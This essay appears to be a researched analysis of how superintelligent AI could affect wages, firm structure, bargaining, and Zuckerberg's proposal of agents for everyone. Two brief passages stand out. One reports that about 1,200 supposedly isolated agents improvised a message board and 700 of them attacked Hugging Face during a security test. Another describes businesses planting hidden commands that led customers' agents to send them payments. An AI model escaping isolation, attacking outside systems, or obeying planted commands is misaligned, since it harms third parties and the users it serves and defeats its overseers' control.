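| 0.5 | 1 | 500.5 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 0.01 | 5,000 | 0.05 |

Each time autonomous machines become ten times better, people lose 99% of their tools and 90% of their wages, while total output rises about tenfold. This can happen without confiscation. When a lathe wears out, its owner does not replace it, because the money would earn more in a data centre.

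Better tools can offset the loss. The wage in this example is 0.25B/A, so it rises only if the technology that helps people (B) improves faster than the technology that works without them (A). This is close to Zuckerberg's condition for a good transition. If human work relied less on tools, with α at one third, B would need to grow only half as fast as A to keep the wage steady.

People could also lose access to tools that machines use more productively. Suppose a baker makes 50 loaves a day with an oven and a robot makes 500 with the same oven. If robots are cheap and plentiful, competition between their owners will raise the rent of an oven to nearly 500 loaves a day. The baker cannot pay more than the 50 he makes, so he has to bake over an open fire, which yields only 5 loaves a day.

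Building more ovens will not help a baker who can't afford to rent one if owners can also build more robots to use them. He earns only what he can make with his bare hands. This would happen to everyone only if superintelligence got more out of each unit of capital than people do in every trade, because a person who could use some tool as well as a robot could still afford to rent it.

### Why a zone without AI may not help

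Neither case contradicts Restrepo's proof, because a zone without AI would now need tools as well as people. For example, a worker in the two-use economy might once have had 1 unit of tools, made 1 unit of goods with them, and earned half of it. After autonomous machines improve until A is 5, her wage has fallen from 0.5 to 0.05.

If she moves to the zone without her old tools, she makes nothing. If she takes them, she makes 1 unit of goods again, but the economy outside loses the 5 units the capital was producing there and the 0.05 her work was adding. Moving with the tools therefore lowers total output by 4.05 units, so it would not happen in an efficient market. The proof that wages could not have fallen relied on the opposite result.

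A participant in the online discussion *Automation only decreases wages if the economy becomes “decreasing returns to scale”* pointed out that workers in this example would be far better off if they walled themselves off from the rest of the economy. That is right about wages if the tools stay in the walled-off area. But a worker who owns her tools would do better by renting them to the outside economy for 5 units than by using them herself to make 1 unit. If someone else owns the tools, that person would lose by leaving them in the area and would have to be forced to do so.

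A wall would therefore help people who have labour to sell but no capital, at the expense of people who have capital. The Amish manage well with little modern technology, but they own their farms.

### The odds of wages below subsistence

In the January 2025 Epoch AI essay where he rejected comparative advantage as a protection, Matthew Barnett also estimated that wages have about a 1 in 3 chance of becoming too low to live on within 20 years and a 2 in 3 chance within 100.

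Barnett treats AGI as an enormous addition to the supply of labour. When many more workers share the same equipment, each one adds less. Doubling the American railway network would require long planning and slow permits, while the world's stock of compute doubles every few years. AGIs might therefore multiply much faster than the things they work with. But AGIs could also build infrastructure and speed up research, and Barnett thinks innovation may well keep wages up for many years.

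He does not expect that to last, because technology has physical limits. If productivity grew by only 1% a year for 30,000 years, it would rise by a factor of about 10¹²⁹, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once innovation slows, scarce land and energy will limit production, and adding more AGIs will lower wages. Human biology used to set a floor on wages, since workers who earned less than subsistence died and the shortage of labour raised wages again, but AGIs need only enough energy to run.

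Barnett uses a standard formula, the Cobb–Douglas function, in which each input receives a fixed share of income. Suppose labour receives 60%, equipment 30% and land 10%. If AGI multiplies the supply of labour by 1,000 and nothing else changes, the wage falls by 94%. If equipment also grows a thousandfold, the wage falls by only half, so the size of the fall depends heavily on whether equipment such as factories and roads can grow as fast as the supply of labour.

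In either case, though, the amount of land a day's pay can rent falls by 99.9%. A wage could therefore keep much of its value in manufactured goods but no longer cover food and a home. Faster innovation would raise the wage measured in goods, but in this formula it would raise land rents by the same proportion.

The odds are Barnett's personal guess. He allowed for laws that protect human workers, customers who prefer to hire people, and a period in which nobody trusts AI to manage things. In October 2025, Barnett and colleagues wrote that wages would collapse under full automation, "potentially below subsistence level", but they gave no new odds.

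### The race between automation and investment

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) models how wages change on the way to full automation. It divides work into very small tasks, such as recognising a student's expression during a lesson, and ranks them by how much compute a machine would need for each. As technology advances, machines can do more of these tasks.

Automation raises wages by making the economy more productive, but it also lowers them by crowding people into fewer tasks. Investment helps workers because the tasks that only people can do become more valuable as capital grows.

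People earn a premium as long as they are scarce compared with machines. In this model, the premium disappears once the automated share of tasks equals capital's share of the economy's total capital and labour. With 10 units of capital per worker, that happens when machines can do ten elevenths (91%) of tasks. In one example with this ratio, wages rise steeply until machines can do about 80% of tasks, then fall by about 85%. Wages can therefore collapse before machines can do everything, and rising wages do not rule out a later collapse.

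Korinek and Suh simulated four scenarios:

| Scenario | Pace of automation | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | The share of tasks left to people shrinks by 1% a year | Keep rising with output, which grows about 2% a year |
| Baseline AGI | Machines can do everything in 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before year 20 |
| Aggressive AGI | Machines can do everything in 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
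| Bout of automation | Machines quickly master most tasks but never all | Collapse, then start recovering around year 9 |

With the numbers Korinek and Suh chose, the wage starts at about 1.4 and falls 64%, to 0.5, if machines can do everything. Trammell called this calculation misguided. The formula has one setting for how easily machines can replace people and another for how much weight each receives. As he describes it, Korinek and Suh match both settings to today's economy, then turn the first all the way up while holding the second fixed. He reported that Korinek had agreed in discussion that there was no particular justification for this method. Other versions of the formula would fit today's economy equally well and lead to entirely different wages.

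The criticism undermines the figure of 0.5 more than the sequence of events. If a worker's pay includes a premium for tasks that machines cannot do, that premium will disappear once machines can do them, whatever the wage is afterward.

The collapse is also compatible with Restrepo's proof. In Korinek and Suh's model, the wage after full automation, 0.5, is what people would earn if machines could do nothing. Full automation takes away everything that working with machines had added to their pay, and Restrepo's theorem guarantees only that they won't earn less than they would without machines.

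Other versions of the model change the outlook for wages. If a natural resource in fixed supply receives 10% of income, wages peak after about 10 years even under business as usual, and the premium is gone after 25. If society reserves enough jobs for people, such as priest and judge, wages can keep growing even when machines could do everything. Automating research can also raise the return to every input, including labour. Slowing automation would benefit workers, but the economy would forgo a growing share of its potential output.

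### What happens if physical work resists automation

Robots may take much longer than software to replace people. *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work* (Kording and Marinescu, 2025) divides the economy into work that people can do remotely and work that requires a body in a particular place. Surgery and classroom teaching count as physical work, however much thought they take. In the model, AI can take over all remote work, and people can move freely into physical jobs.

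Kording and Marinescu assume that intellectual and physical work are complements. A bakery with the best possible recipes and schedules can still bake only as much as its ovens hold, so extra intelligence eventually adds almost nothing, which they call intelligence saturation.

Workers who leave remote jobs crowd into physical ones, which lowers wages, but cheap intelligence also raises wages by making physical work more productive. With fixed amounts of AI and equipment, wages in the baseline simulation first rise and then fall as automation proceeds. If the amount of physical equipment is doubled, wages rise more steeply and peak higher.

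If the stock of AI instead doubles every six months during a five-year period of automation, wages rise quickly and then level off. Wages also don't fall if the stock doubles every two years. But if online products can easily replace physical goods and services, wages fall before AI has taken over all the remote work and grow slowly afterwards.

Under the model's assumptions, automation can lower wages only if a growing share of people work in physical jobs, so a shift toward those jobs would be a warning sign. Kording and Marinescu saw no such shift in the research available in 2025.

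Their evidence for saturation is less convincing when applied to superintelligence. They point out, for example, that people with very high IQs are not proportionately more successful, but this tells us little about systems that could design better robots. The price of an industrial robot fell from over $100,000 in 1995 to about $20,000 in 2025, which is slow compared with computing. If that pace continued, physical work could support wages for a long time. Superintelligence with capable robots would do this work too, and wages would then depend on the assumptions that separate the models of full automation:

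| Assumption | What happens to wages |
|---|---|
| Only compute and skill are scarce | They stop growing, but their total is no lower than in an economy without compute |
| Returns are constant, and machines are imperfect substitutes for people | They rise as machines multiply, if all capital is of one kind |
| Returns are constant, and machines are perfect substitutes for people | They settle at a level that theory does not determine |
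| Machines are perfect substitutes for people, and land or energy is limited | They fall as machines multiply, possibly below subsistence |
| Autonomous machines improve much faster than tools for people | They fall towards zero as capital leaves human work |
| Superintelligence gets more out of every tool than people do | They fall to what people can make with their bare hands |
| Society reserves enough jobs for people | They can keep rising |
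| AI takes over remote work, but physical work still needs people | They rise and level off if AI capital grows fast enough, and may otherwise rise and then fall |

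## When AI-run firms drive out firms staffed by people

In Restrepo's model, a worker's value is set by the compute it would take to replace them, whoever employs them. That is reasonable if returns to scale are constant, because merging or splitting firms then leaves total output unchanged. But most people sell their work through a firm, so a coder's pay depends on the colleagues who write the manual and find the customers. She can lose her job when a rival makes the whole product more cheaply, even if no machine codes as well as she does.

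In *Organizing Intelligence*, Imas, Koh and Legg (2026) model this competition between whole firms. All three work at Google DeepMind, the AI laboratory that Legg co-founded. They present their results as scenarios rather than forecasts, and illustrate most of them with an imaginary economy of fourteen people.

### Why firms made of people stop growing

A firm's competence, in their terms, is how much each worker produces at a given size. Its coordination determines how output per worker changes as the firm grows. A larger firm can divide work more finely, which helps, but each person has to keep up with more colleagues. Two people building a program side by side can keep the whole design in their heads and fix mismatches immediately. A team of twenty spends more time in meetings and loses details whenever work changes hands, and its members start to pursue the aims of their own subgroup.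 Beyond some size the losses outweigh the gains, which is why one firm doesn't employ everyone.

Imas and colleagues give every person and every AI a coordination score. In a firm of m workers with competence L and average coordination c, output per worker is

L × e^(1.75m/(1+m)) × (1+m)^(c−1)

The middle term is the gain from dividing work, which levels off as the firm grows. The last term is the net cost of coordinating, which keeps rising with size as long as c is below 1. Output per worker therefore peaks at a size of 1.75/(1 − c) − 1:

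| Average coordination | Best size of the firm |
|---|---|
| 0.75 | 6 |
| 0.78 | 7 |
| 0.95 | 34 |
| 0.99 | 174 |
| 1 or more | No limit |

Better skills raise output at every firm size but don't change the best size. Imas and colleagues admit that the formula is a little ad hoc, but they prove their main results about firm size under more general assumptions.

### Fourteen people without AI

The economy has six coders, who score 9 at coding and 1 at writing, and six writers, who score the reverse. All twelve specialists have a coordination score of 0.75. Two coordinators score only 1 at both tasks but 0.97 at coordination.

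The product needs both code and writing, so a firm's competence is the harmonic mean of its average skills in the two, which stays low if either skill is low. Six coders with average skills of 9 in code and 1 in writing have a competence of 2/(1/9 + 1/1) = 1.8. Their firm makes 5.0 units per coder and sells them at 0.30 each, and each coder earns 1.49. Pay and prices here are in multiples of the cost of running one copy of an AI.

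If three coders and three writers form a firm instead, its average skill is 5 in both coding and writing, so its competence is 5. Output per person rises to 13.8 units and pay to 4.13, although nobody's skills have improved. Imas and colleagues call this mosaic intelligence. A coordinator working alone would earn 0.70, less than anyone else. On a team with three coders and three writers, the coordinator makes the other six more productive and earns 2.41, while the specialists each earn 4.15.

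Some evidence suggests that real people fit together in this way. 新智元's *0裁员，专家工资先降30%！DeepMind联创推演AI第一刀* (2026), a Chinese report on the research, describes a test of 100 people in six fields. A person's score in one field barely predicted their score in another, and pairs with complementary strengths did 32% better than random pairs.

### How pay changes as the AI improves

Now suppose firms can rent any number of copies of an AI at a price of 1 each. There are two markets, a very large one and a niche market in which buyers would take at most 200 units even if they were free. People who stay out of production get something worth 0.25. Imas and colleagues compare four kinds of AI:

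| | AI's skill at each task | AI's coordination | Price of what specialists make | Specialist's pay | Coordinator's pay | People in work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | | | 0.30 | 4.15 | 2.41 | 14 |
| Minimal AGI | 1.69 | 0.78 | 0.20 | 2.90 | 1.30 | 14 |
| Supercompetent AI | 12 | 0.78 | 0.03 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 14 |
| Supercooperative AI | 1.69 | 1.60 | 0.03 | 0.41 | 0.25 | 13 |
| Superintelligence | 12 | 1.05 | 0.02 | 0.27 | 0.25 | 12 |

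Minimal AGI matches the average of the fourteen people when each works alone. A good human team still produces more than two and a half times as much per member as a firm of seven AI copies, so everyone keeps a job. But AI firms can multiply until the price falls to their costs, which lowers pay across the economy. A specialist now earns 2.90 because she saves an AI firm 2.9 copies. Restrepo sets wages by the same rule.

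The supercompetent AI is better at both tasks than any person, but its firms still work best with about seven members. Coordinators are now worth more than specialists because they can make very capable AI copies more productive. They would come last in any individual test, yet they become the best-paid people, though on a fifth of their old wage. The specialists form two human-only teams in the niche market.

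Supercooperative AI has only average skills, but its coordination score is above 1. This removes the coordinators' advantage, and they lose about half of their work. With superintelligence, which is better than people in both skills and coordination, neither coordinator has a job, but all twelve specialists still do.

The specialists keep their jobs, but their pay falls by 94% from the top row to the bottom. Although it buys about 14 units of the product in every row, rent becomes a problem, as it did for the bakers. A rent fixed at 1 would be a quarter of a specialist's pay in the top row and almost four times her pay in the bottom row.

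### One giant firm and a small refuge

Once the AI coordination score exceeds 1, firms have increasing returns to scale, meaning each AI copy produces more when its firm has more copies. If a firm that is already large grows tenfold, output per copy rises by about 12% with a score of 1.05 and roughly quadruples with a score of 1.60. Two rivals can therefore always cut their costs by merging. Imas and colleagues prove that as the market grows, almost all output comes from firms about as large as the market itself.

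AI-run firms might drive out firms staffed by people partly because copies of one model can hand over their complete working state, while a person can only summarise what they know. The copies can also pursue one common objective instead of separate careers.

A small market limits this advantage. Fewer than four copies of the superintelligent AI could supply everything the niche buyers want, at 0.0195 a unit. A specialist in a team of six makes 13.8 units, so human teams are cheaper as long as each member accepts a wage below 0.27. The specialists accept this because they would otherwise earn 0.25. Comparative advantage therefore keeps them employed, but at a low wage.

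The refuge also depends on the model's assumption that each firm operates in only one market. A real company could serve thousands of small markets with the same agents and accumulated knowledge. If the gains from scale carried over between markets, a market's small size would no longer protect anyone.

### Losing work one person at a time or all at once

Imas and colleagues compare ways people can lose work by raising what people get outside production from 0.25 to 1, so that a person costs at least as much as an AI copy.

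In one case people and AI work in the same firm. The AI's coordination stays at 0.96 while its skill at both tasks rises from 3 to 3.4. At the start, a niche firm of eleven members includes 4.6 specialists (the model allows fractions of a person). When the AI's skill reaches 3.15, the firm employs 2.4 specialists, and at about 3.3 it employs none. Each improvement shifts the best mix slightly, so people leave gradually. However, before this gradual decline starts, AI has already driven the human-only firms out of the niche, and most of the twelve specialists are out of work.

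In the other case, the AI's skill stays at 4 while its coordination score rises from 0.80. All twelve specialists have jobs at first, some of them in mixed firms. As the AI improves, they move into human-only firms without any change in total employment. At a coordination score of about 0.85, an AI firm of eleven copies makes 13.8 units per copy, the same as a human team makes per member. Just past that point, AI-only firms are cheaper than any human firm, and all twelve specialists lose their jobs at the same time.

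The AI never coded as well as the coders, and a balanced human team still had higher competence, 5 against the AI's 4. The AI won because it worked well in larger teams. Its coordination was far below 1, so people can lose their firms long before a giant firm is possible.

People could lose work gradually or suddenly, depending on whether mixed teams outperform separate ones. If people and AI have complementary skills and coordinate equally well, mixed firms win and people lose work gradually. If they have the same skills but one side coordinates better, each works best in its own firms, so a human firm survives or fails as a whole. Real firms in the same trade have different costs, so they would fail over months or years rather than all at once.

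Employment figures would give little warning of the sudden case, but pay would give more because it falls from 1.14 to 1 before the human firms close. In a note announcing the research, Imas predicted that AI's effects will probably appear in wages before employment.

### How well AI agents work together now

Imas and colleagues judge that today's AI systems are exceptionally skilled but coordinate poorly. They cite tests where teams of AI agents failed 41 to 87% of tasks. In other tests, adding agents lowered performance on sequential planning by 39 to 70%, and uncoordinated groups multiplied errors up to 17-fold.

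Some of this evidence is from 2025, when systems were weaker. *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) tested Llama-3.1-70B, a model from 2024, and found that accuracy on logical reasoning fell by 27% as the number of agents grew from one to eight. This result is weak evidence about the agents that firms can rent now.

In September 2026 OpenAI set thousands of agents to work on the Navier–Stokes problem, and they had a proof after 88 hours and about 2.7 million messages. Mollick (2026), in *The Dot and the Swarm*, had expected that people would need to design such an organisation much as they build a company. He changed his mind because OpenAI had supplied only the goals, a few groups and one change of direction, and the agents arranged the rest. Imas and colleagues list a July incident as a breakdown, and it was a serious failure of control, but it also partly supports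 Mollick's new view because it took a good deal of coordination. During a security test, about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents improvised a message board, and 700 of them mounted a joint attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

Still, organising a large group does not guarantee that its output will grow faster than its size. According to 许 in *88小时抵一个人思考4000年！*, the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown credited at most 10% of the proof to multi-agent work and the rest to the strength of the underlying model. Brown said that agents divide tasks and check one another without being told to, but lose effort to duplicated work and communication.

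Clark (2026), in *Import AI 475*, reports an analysis by the philosopher Toby Ord, which found that ten times as many agents achieve only what a single agent could with three to five times the computing. The main benefit is speed, since four agents used twice as much computing as one but could finish in half the time. For a giant firm to form, ten times the agents would have to produce more than ten times the output.

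Newer designs have moved the limit. In *Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination* (2026), agents post to a shared pool of messages and search it, so the amount each agent reads doesn't grow with the group. Performance kept improving up to 128 agents. A November test on software development, *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), found that efficiency per agent rose with team size, then declined. Human firms in the model show the same rise and decline.

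Identical copies of an AI tend to make the same mistakes. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) offers a way to estimate from a small trial whether extra agents still add independent evidence.

None of these results shows increasing returns, so a single giant firm seems some way off. They give less reason to doubt that human firms could disappear suddenly, since that requires only that AI agents coordinate better than people do. In most of the tests, many agents also worked on the same problem. A firm that serves a million customers can assign different customers to each agent, so its output may grow almost in proportion to its size.

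### What happens if the assumptions change

Much of the human advantage in the model depends on the assumption that all AI copies have the same skills, while people come in complementary types. If developers made one AI with a coder's skills and another with a writer's, firms could rent an AI copy of any specialist for 1. No human specialist could then earn much more than 1, even at the stage where they earn 2.90 in the model.

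The price of compute also never changes. If chips were scarce and the rent for a copy doubled, specialists in the superintelligence case would earn roughly twice as much, as Noah Smith's argument implies. But at the fixed price, they earn only 8% more than they could get without working, so a 7% drop in the price of compute would erase that margin if nothing else changed. If the price fell at the 13-fold yearly rate that Epoch AI measured for AI costs, this would take less than two weeks.

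The result describes an AI only just past the threshold of superintelligence, and Imas and colleagues stress that they do not consider what happens to human employment if the AI improves further. This limit matters because, under their condition for a machine-only economy, firms employ nobody once an AI is better than every possible human team and costs no more per copy than people would accept in pay.

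### What a giant firm would charge

The model also assumes that the giant firm only breaks even. If it charged more than its costs, an outsider could offer to replace the entire industry on terms that left workers and buyers no worse off. In practice, the outsider would need to match the giant firm's size from the first day, because a smaller firm would have higher costs. It might not find enough chips or customers to start at that size.

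The model's demand curve shows what the firm could do if nobody else could enter. For every 200 units that buyers would take for free, it can sell 200 × (1 − p/0.3) units at a price of p. Its cost per unit is close to zero, so its profit is highest at a price of 0.15:

| | Price | Units sold | Gain to buyers | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rivals can enter | Near 0 | 200 | 30 | Near 0 |
| Entry is blocked | 0.15 | 100 | 7.5 | 15 |
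| Entry is blocked and each buyer pays a different price | Up to 0.30 | 200 | Near 0 | 30 |

Buyers gain the difference between what they would be willing to pay and what they do pay. At a single price of 0.15, they get a quarter of the possible gain, the owners get half, and the rest is lost because some people go without. Even so, the price is half what it was before AI and below the 0.20 that competing firms charge under minimal AGI.

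The bottom row may describe a superintelligent firm better, because such a firm could estimate what each customer would pay. It would then produce as much as a competitive industry, but almost all the benefit would go to its owners. Imas and colleagues think regulation, rival AI providers, limited capacity and rigid supply contracts would probably prevent a single firm from taking over.

A single high price would benefit workers in one way. At 0.15 a unit, a specialist on a human team could earn 2.07 in the large market, almost eight times what superintelligence leaves her in the niche. Human firms could return, and the dominant AI-run firm might tolerate them while they were small. But it could at any time cut its price to a level that covered its own costs but not theirs.

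## Whether a superintelligent agent for everyone makes people competitive

If only the dominant firm has superintelligence, firms staffed by people survive only as long as it lets them. Zuckerberg wrote in Meta's August 2026 essay that if only one business had superintelligence, it would outcompete all the others. He proposes giving superintelligence to everyone, so that small groups of people with personal agents can run companies "at significant scale".

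### The superintelligent lawyer

He supports this with a thought experiment. If only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person would have an unfair advantage in court, even when wrong on the merits. If everyone had one, courts would decide cases more fairly than they do today, when one side can often afford a much better lawyer. Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*, also expect agents to give ordinary people the kind of help that lawyers, brokers and personal assistants now give mainly to the wealthy.

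The argument for equal access is persuasive for courts, because two equally good lawyers cancel each other out and the outcome then depends on the merits of the case. A tenant whose landlord has wrongly kept her deposit has a good claim even before she has a lawyer. Equally good agents also cancel out when two sellers compete, so the sale depends on what else each seller offers. Equal access would remove an unfair advantage, but buyers would still have no reason to choose someone who offers nothing besides the agent.

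### What the auction would make equal

Zuckerberg plans to offer a free version to billions of people and hold an auction for those who want more compute. He says the auction will guarantee everyone the lowest possible price and allocate capacity to whatever people collectively value most.

An auction measures value by what people will pay. Suppose Meta has 1,000 agent-hours to sell, and a large firm could earn $10 from every hour. A designer could earn $12 from her first extra hour and $4 from her second. The price settles at about $10, so she buys one hour and the firm buys 999. At any lower price, buyers would want more hours than Meta has, but $10 is too high for most of what she wanted to do. *No Zuckerberg, The Future is Not Just For Individuals* (Brandtzaeg, 2026) makes the same objection, that auctions allocate by purchasing power rather than need.

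Everyone could therefore have the same model while some people run it a thousand times as much. Those people would be less than a thousand times as capable. If Toby Ord's estimate of the gain from adding agents held at every scale, a thousand times as many agents would be worth 27 to 125 times the computing, which is still a very large lead.

In discussing crime, Zuckerberg says he expects wide access to superintelligence to be safe partly because the police and military will have more compute and can "generate significantly more intelligence from the same models". If extra compute lets the police outwit a criminal who has the same model, it should also let a large firm outwit a small one. A court can restrict this kind of advantage by limiting the length of briefs and the number of motions, but markets have few such rules.

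### When everyone can make the same lamp

Suppose access were equal. The designer's agent spends $1,000 of compute on nine designs for a reading lamp and keeps the best, for which buyers would pay up to $54. An automated workshop makes and ships each lamp for $20. In the first month she sells 100 lamps at $50 and has $2,000 left after paying for the workshop and the compute.

Anyone can now ask an agent for a similar lamp. Copying costs only $50 of compute, because the agent can inspect the original. New sellers keep entering as long as the price more than covers their costs. If each expects to sell 100 lamps, the price falls to about $20.50. Economists call this free entry, and it pushes profit towards zero. Buyers save $29.50 on each lamp, and the designer earns almost nothing from then on.

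Her income depends on how soon others copy the lamp. She needs about ten days to sell the 34 lamps, at $50 each, that would cover the cost of the compute. If copies appear sooner, she loses money on the design. Zuckerberg writes that AI companies already copy one another's innovations within months, and an agent should need much less time to copy a lamp. A patent would slow the copying, though superintelligent agents would presumably be good at designing around patents.

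The owner of a business that makes zero profit normally still earns an income. A plumber in a competitive town may make no profit in the economist's sense, but the price of a repair includes pay for her hours, because otherwise nobody would do the work. Owners can earn less of this pay as agents do more of the work of running a business. In the lamp business, the agent had the idea, arranged production and dealt with the buyers. Nobody has to give up working hours to enter the trade, so the competitive price doesn't include a wage for the owner.

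This is a problem mainly where buyers will not pay more for anything beyond a basic product. In *Relative superintelligence and competitive dynamics*, Rinesi (2026) simulated markets in which AI lowers the cost of production, especially for sophisticated products. Where buyers pay nothing for extra sophistication, as on social networks, prices collapse for every kind of producer. In fields such as biotechnology, where buyers reward any improvement, the most capable producers make much better products and charge more for them. The simulation illustrates the logic but does not test it, because Rinesi chose the supply and demand curves.

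Superintelligent agents could also help buyers judge quality, which would make more markets resemble the biotechnology market. Sellers could then earn more than their costs, but only if their products were better than everyone else's.

### A designer against a firm with a million agents

Now a large firm with a million agents enters the lamp market, where the designer has one agent. Each agent can finish nine designs a month, and the value of a design to buyers is equally likely to fall anywhere between $0 and $60. The best of n designs is worth 60 × n/(n + 1) dollars on average. Extra designs soon add very little, so the firm uses only 111 agents for lamps. The rest are enough to enter about 9,000 other markets on the same scale.

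| | Designs tried | Average value of the best one | Cost of compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| The designer | 9 | $54.00 | $1,000 |
| The firm | 999 | $59.94 | $111,000 |

The firm has 111 times the designer's compute, but its lamp is only 11% better. If nobody can copy that lamp, the firm still takes the whole market. A buyer gains $34 when the designer sells her lamp at her cost of $20. The firm can charge just under $25.94 and leave the buyer with slightly more than $34, so the designer sells nothing. Her lamp will turn out better than the firm's about once in 112 attempts.

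If copying is easy, everyone sells the firm's better lamp at cost, so neither the firm nor the designer profits from it. Without copying, the designer still has little to gain, because the firm usually has the better design. Increasing returns within the firm would widen the gap between them.

She has a better chance in a small market. The firm has to sell about 18,700 lamps to cover the cost of its compute, so it would not try 999 designs for a product only a few hundred people want. The example also assumes all buyers have the same taste. If some preferred her style, she could keep those customers even if most people chose the firm's lamp.

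### What an owner can still bring

Equal agents cancel out, but owners may have other advantages:

| Advantage | Who mostly holds it | What could weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Capital | Wealthy people and large firms | Cheaper production, which lowers the cost of starting |
| Data about customers | Platforms and large firms | Customers who let their own agents share it |
| A known brand | Established firms and some individuals | Agents that compare the products directly |
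| A licence | Professionals and regulated firms | Changes in the law |
| A good location | Landowners | Cheap delivery |
| Trust | Anyone with long-standing customers | Reliable ways to check a stranger's record |
| Private knowledge of a need | Anyone | The first sale, which reveals it |

Large firms and wealthy people hold most of the capital, data and land. A tenant with a good location may lose the benefit when the landlord raises the rent. Trust and private knowledge are much more widely spread, and they are the most promising advantages for someone who starts with little.

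For example, the designer's father has arthritis and cannot turn a small switch. She realises that a lamp he could switch on by pressing anywhere on its base would sell. Her agent is no cleverer than the firm's agents, but she has given it a fact they don't have. Zuckerberg's heroes are people like her, such as the Wright brothers, who worked in a bicycle shop and believed that people could fly. Her advantage is real, but it may end soon after the lamp goes on sale.

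She also has to reach her customers. Pattison and colleagues expect users' agents to search across platforms and make switching between services easier, which should help an unknown seller. But platforms can keep those agents out. Amazon and WhatsApp restrict automated access in their terms of service, and Amazon has won a preliminary injunction against Perplexity, a company that makes AI agents. Pattison and colleagues see a standard emerging from that case that requires an agent to have the platform's permission as well as its user's.

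### How AI agents bargain for people

Even when a small seller has something to offer, the price depends on bargaining. In the earlier trade between a person and an AI, any price between 2 and 10 reports for a design left both sides better off. If each side sends an agent to negotiate, the side with the better agent may get most of the gain from the trade.

In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine AI models bargain over real cars, homes and electronic devices. The buyer's agent was given a budget and tried to get the largest discount, while the seller's agent was given the wholesale price and tried to maximise profit. Each model played both roles against every other model, in negotiations of up to 30 rounds.

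The baseline was a set of deals in which both sides used DeepSeek-R1, one of the stronger models. When a weaker model sold to DeepSeek-R1, its revenue was 7 to 14% lower. Its profits must have fallen by a larger percentage, because wholesale costs stayed the same. Weaker buyers paid 1 to 2% more and made costlier mistakes. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, exceeded its budget in 12% of cases, compared with 2% for DeepSeek-R1.

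These agents did not represent anyone, so the experiment could not show whether people on the losing side would notice. *Project Deal* (2026) could show this, because the AI company Anthropic had its Claude models trade real belongings for 69 of its employees. Each employee had a $100 budget and told Claude in a short interview what they wanted to buy and sell, but could not intervene after that.

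Anthropic ran four versions of the market at once. In two, every agent used Opus 4.5, then its most advanced model. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting Haiku 4.5, its smallest model. The employees honoured the deals from one of the Opus-only versions, in which the agents made 186 trades worth just over $4,000.

In the mixed versions, people made about two more deals when Opus represented them. For the same item, Opus sellers got $2.68 more on average and Opus buyers paid $2.45 less, which is a lot when the median price was $12. Haiku sold a broken folding bike for $38, while Opus sold the same bike to the same buyer for $65.

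The people with the weaker agent did not seem to notice their disadvantage. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, Haiku's deals had an average rating of 4.06 and Opus's 4.05. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed version and Opus in the other, 17 preferred the Opus results and 11 the Haiku results. Chance could easily produce that split, but 28 people are also too few to rule out a modest preference for Opus. Anthropic had shown everyone the results of all four versions before the survey. In an ordinary market, people would not see what a better agent could have got them, so the disadvantage would be even harder to spot.

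Telling an agent to bargain hard had no significant effect on prices or on the chance of a sale. However, Anthropic notes that Imas, Lee and Misra (2025) found that the way people instruct their agents does affect the results. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) cites related work by Imas and others in which outcomes still varied a good deal with the person the agent represented. How much owners can improve their agents' bargaining is therefore unsettled.

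Finding the right seller is also difficult. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) simulated a market in which customers' agents ordered meals or hired contractors through the agents of up to 300 businesses. When customers' agents received a list of the three best matches, those running on GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, two of the models tested, came close to the best possible result for customers.

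But the agents usually took the first acceptable offer, choosing the first offer 60 to 100% of the time and the third almost never. A business could therefore gain more by answering faster than by improving its product, which favours firms with compute to spare. When the list of businesses grew from 3 to 100, customers' total gain fell by 4% with GPT-4o and by 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. These results weaken an unknown seller's hope that agents will search more widely than people do.

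Some agents were also easy to cheat. When a business hid commands to the customer's agent in its own description, agents running on GPT-4o and two small open models often sent all the payments to that business. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost immune. If free services run on smaller models, their users may be more exposed to such tricks.

All these models are now old, and newer ones may behave differently. But even perfect agents would not make the two sides equal, because an agent cannot change how soon each side needs the money. In a bargaining model that the economist Ariel Rubinstein published in 1982, two perfect bargainers take turns making offers, and each round of delay reduces what the deal is worth to them. If a round reduces the deal's value by 10% for the designer, whose rent is due, but by only 1% for a large firm, she gets 8 or 9% of the gains from the trade, depending on who makes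 the first offer.

Automation would also let the firm use this advantage more often. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* describes how companies could negotiate individually with suppliers that are now too small to be worth it.

### Depending on the supplier of the agent

Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who has argued for decades that control of AI should be widely distributed, answered Zuckerberg's essay on the day it appeared. According to Shimabukuro, who edits the ETC Journal, Goertzel agreed with the goal but objected that balancing power among a system's users does not distribute power over the system itself. He called the arrangement "home ownership in a company town", because people would have access but not power if every agent ran on Meta's infrastructure under Meta's licences.

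Brandtzaeg similarly argues that the companies with the data centres will still decide which models exist, how they behave and what they cost. In an article for the Lowy Institute, Trajano and Luyt argue that distributing AI through one company may strengthen that company. They recall that in 2015 Zuckerberg defended subsidised Facebook access in developing countries as a way to support people's rights, but argue that Facebook benefited most.

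This dependence could be expensive for the designer. She earns $3,000 from her first month of lamp sales, after paying to make the lamps. If only one company could supply an agent good enough for the job, it could charge her nearly all of the $3,000 for compute.

The supplier might also learn about the lamp for people with arthritis before any customer does. Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) reported that Meta's policies let it train its AI on nearly every interaction, though Meta had recently added an incognito mode. Zuckerberg promises a fully private mode in which even Meta cannot see what people tell their agents. If it works as he describes, the designer could keep the idea from Meta until the lamp goes on sale.

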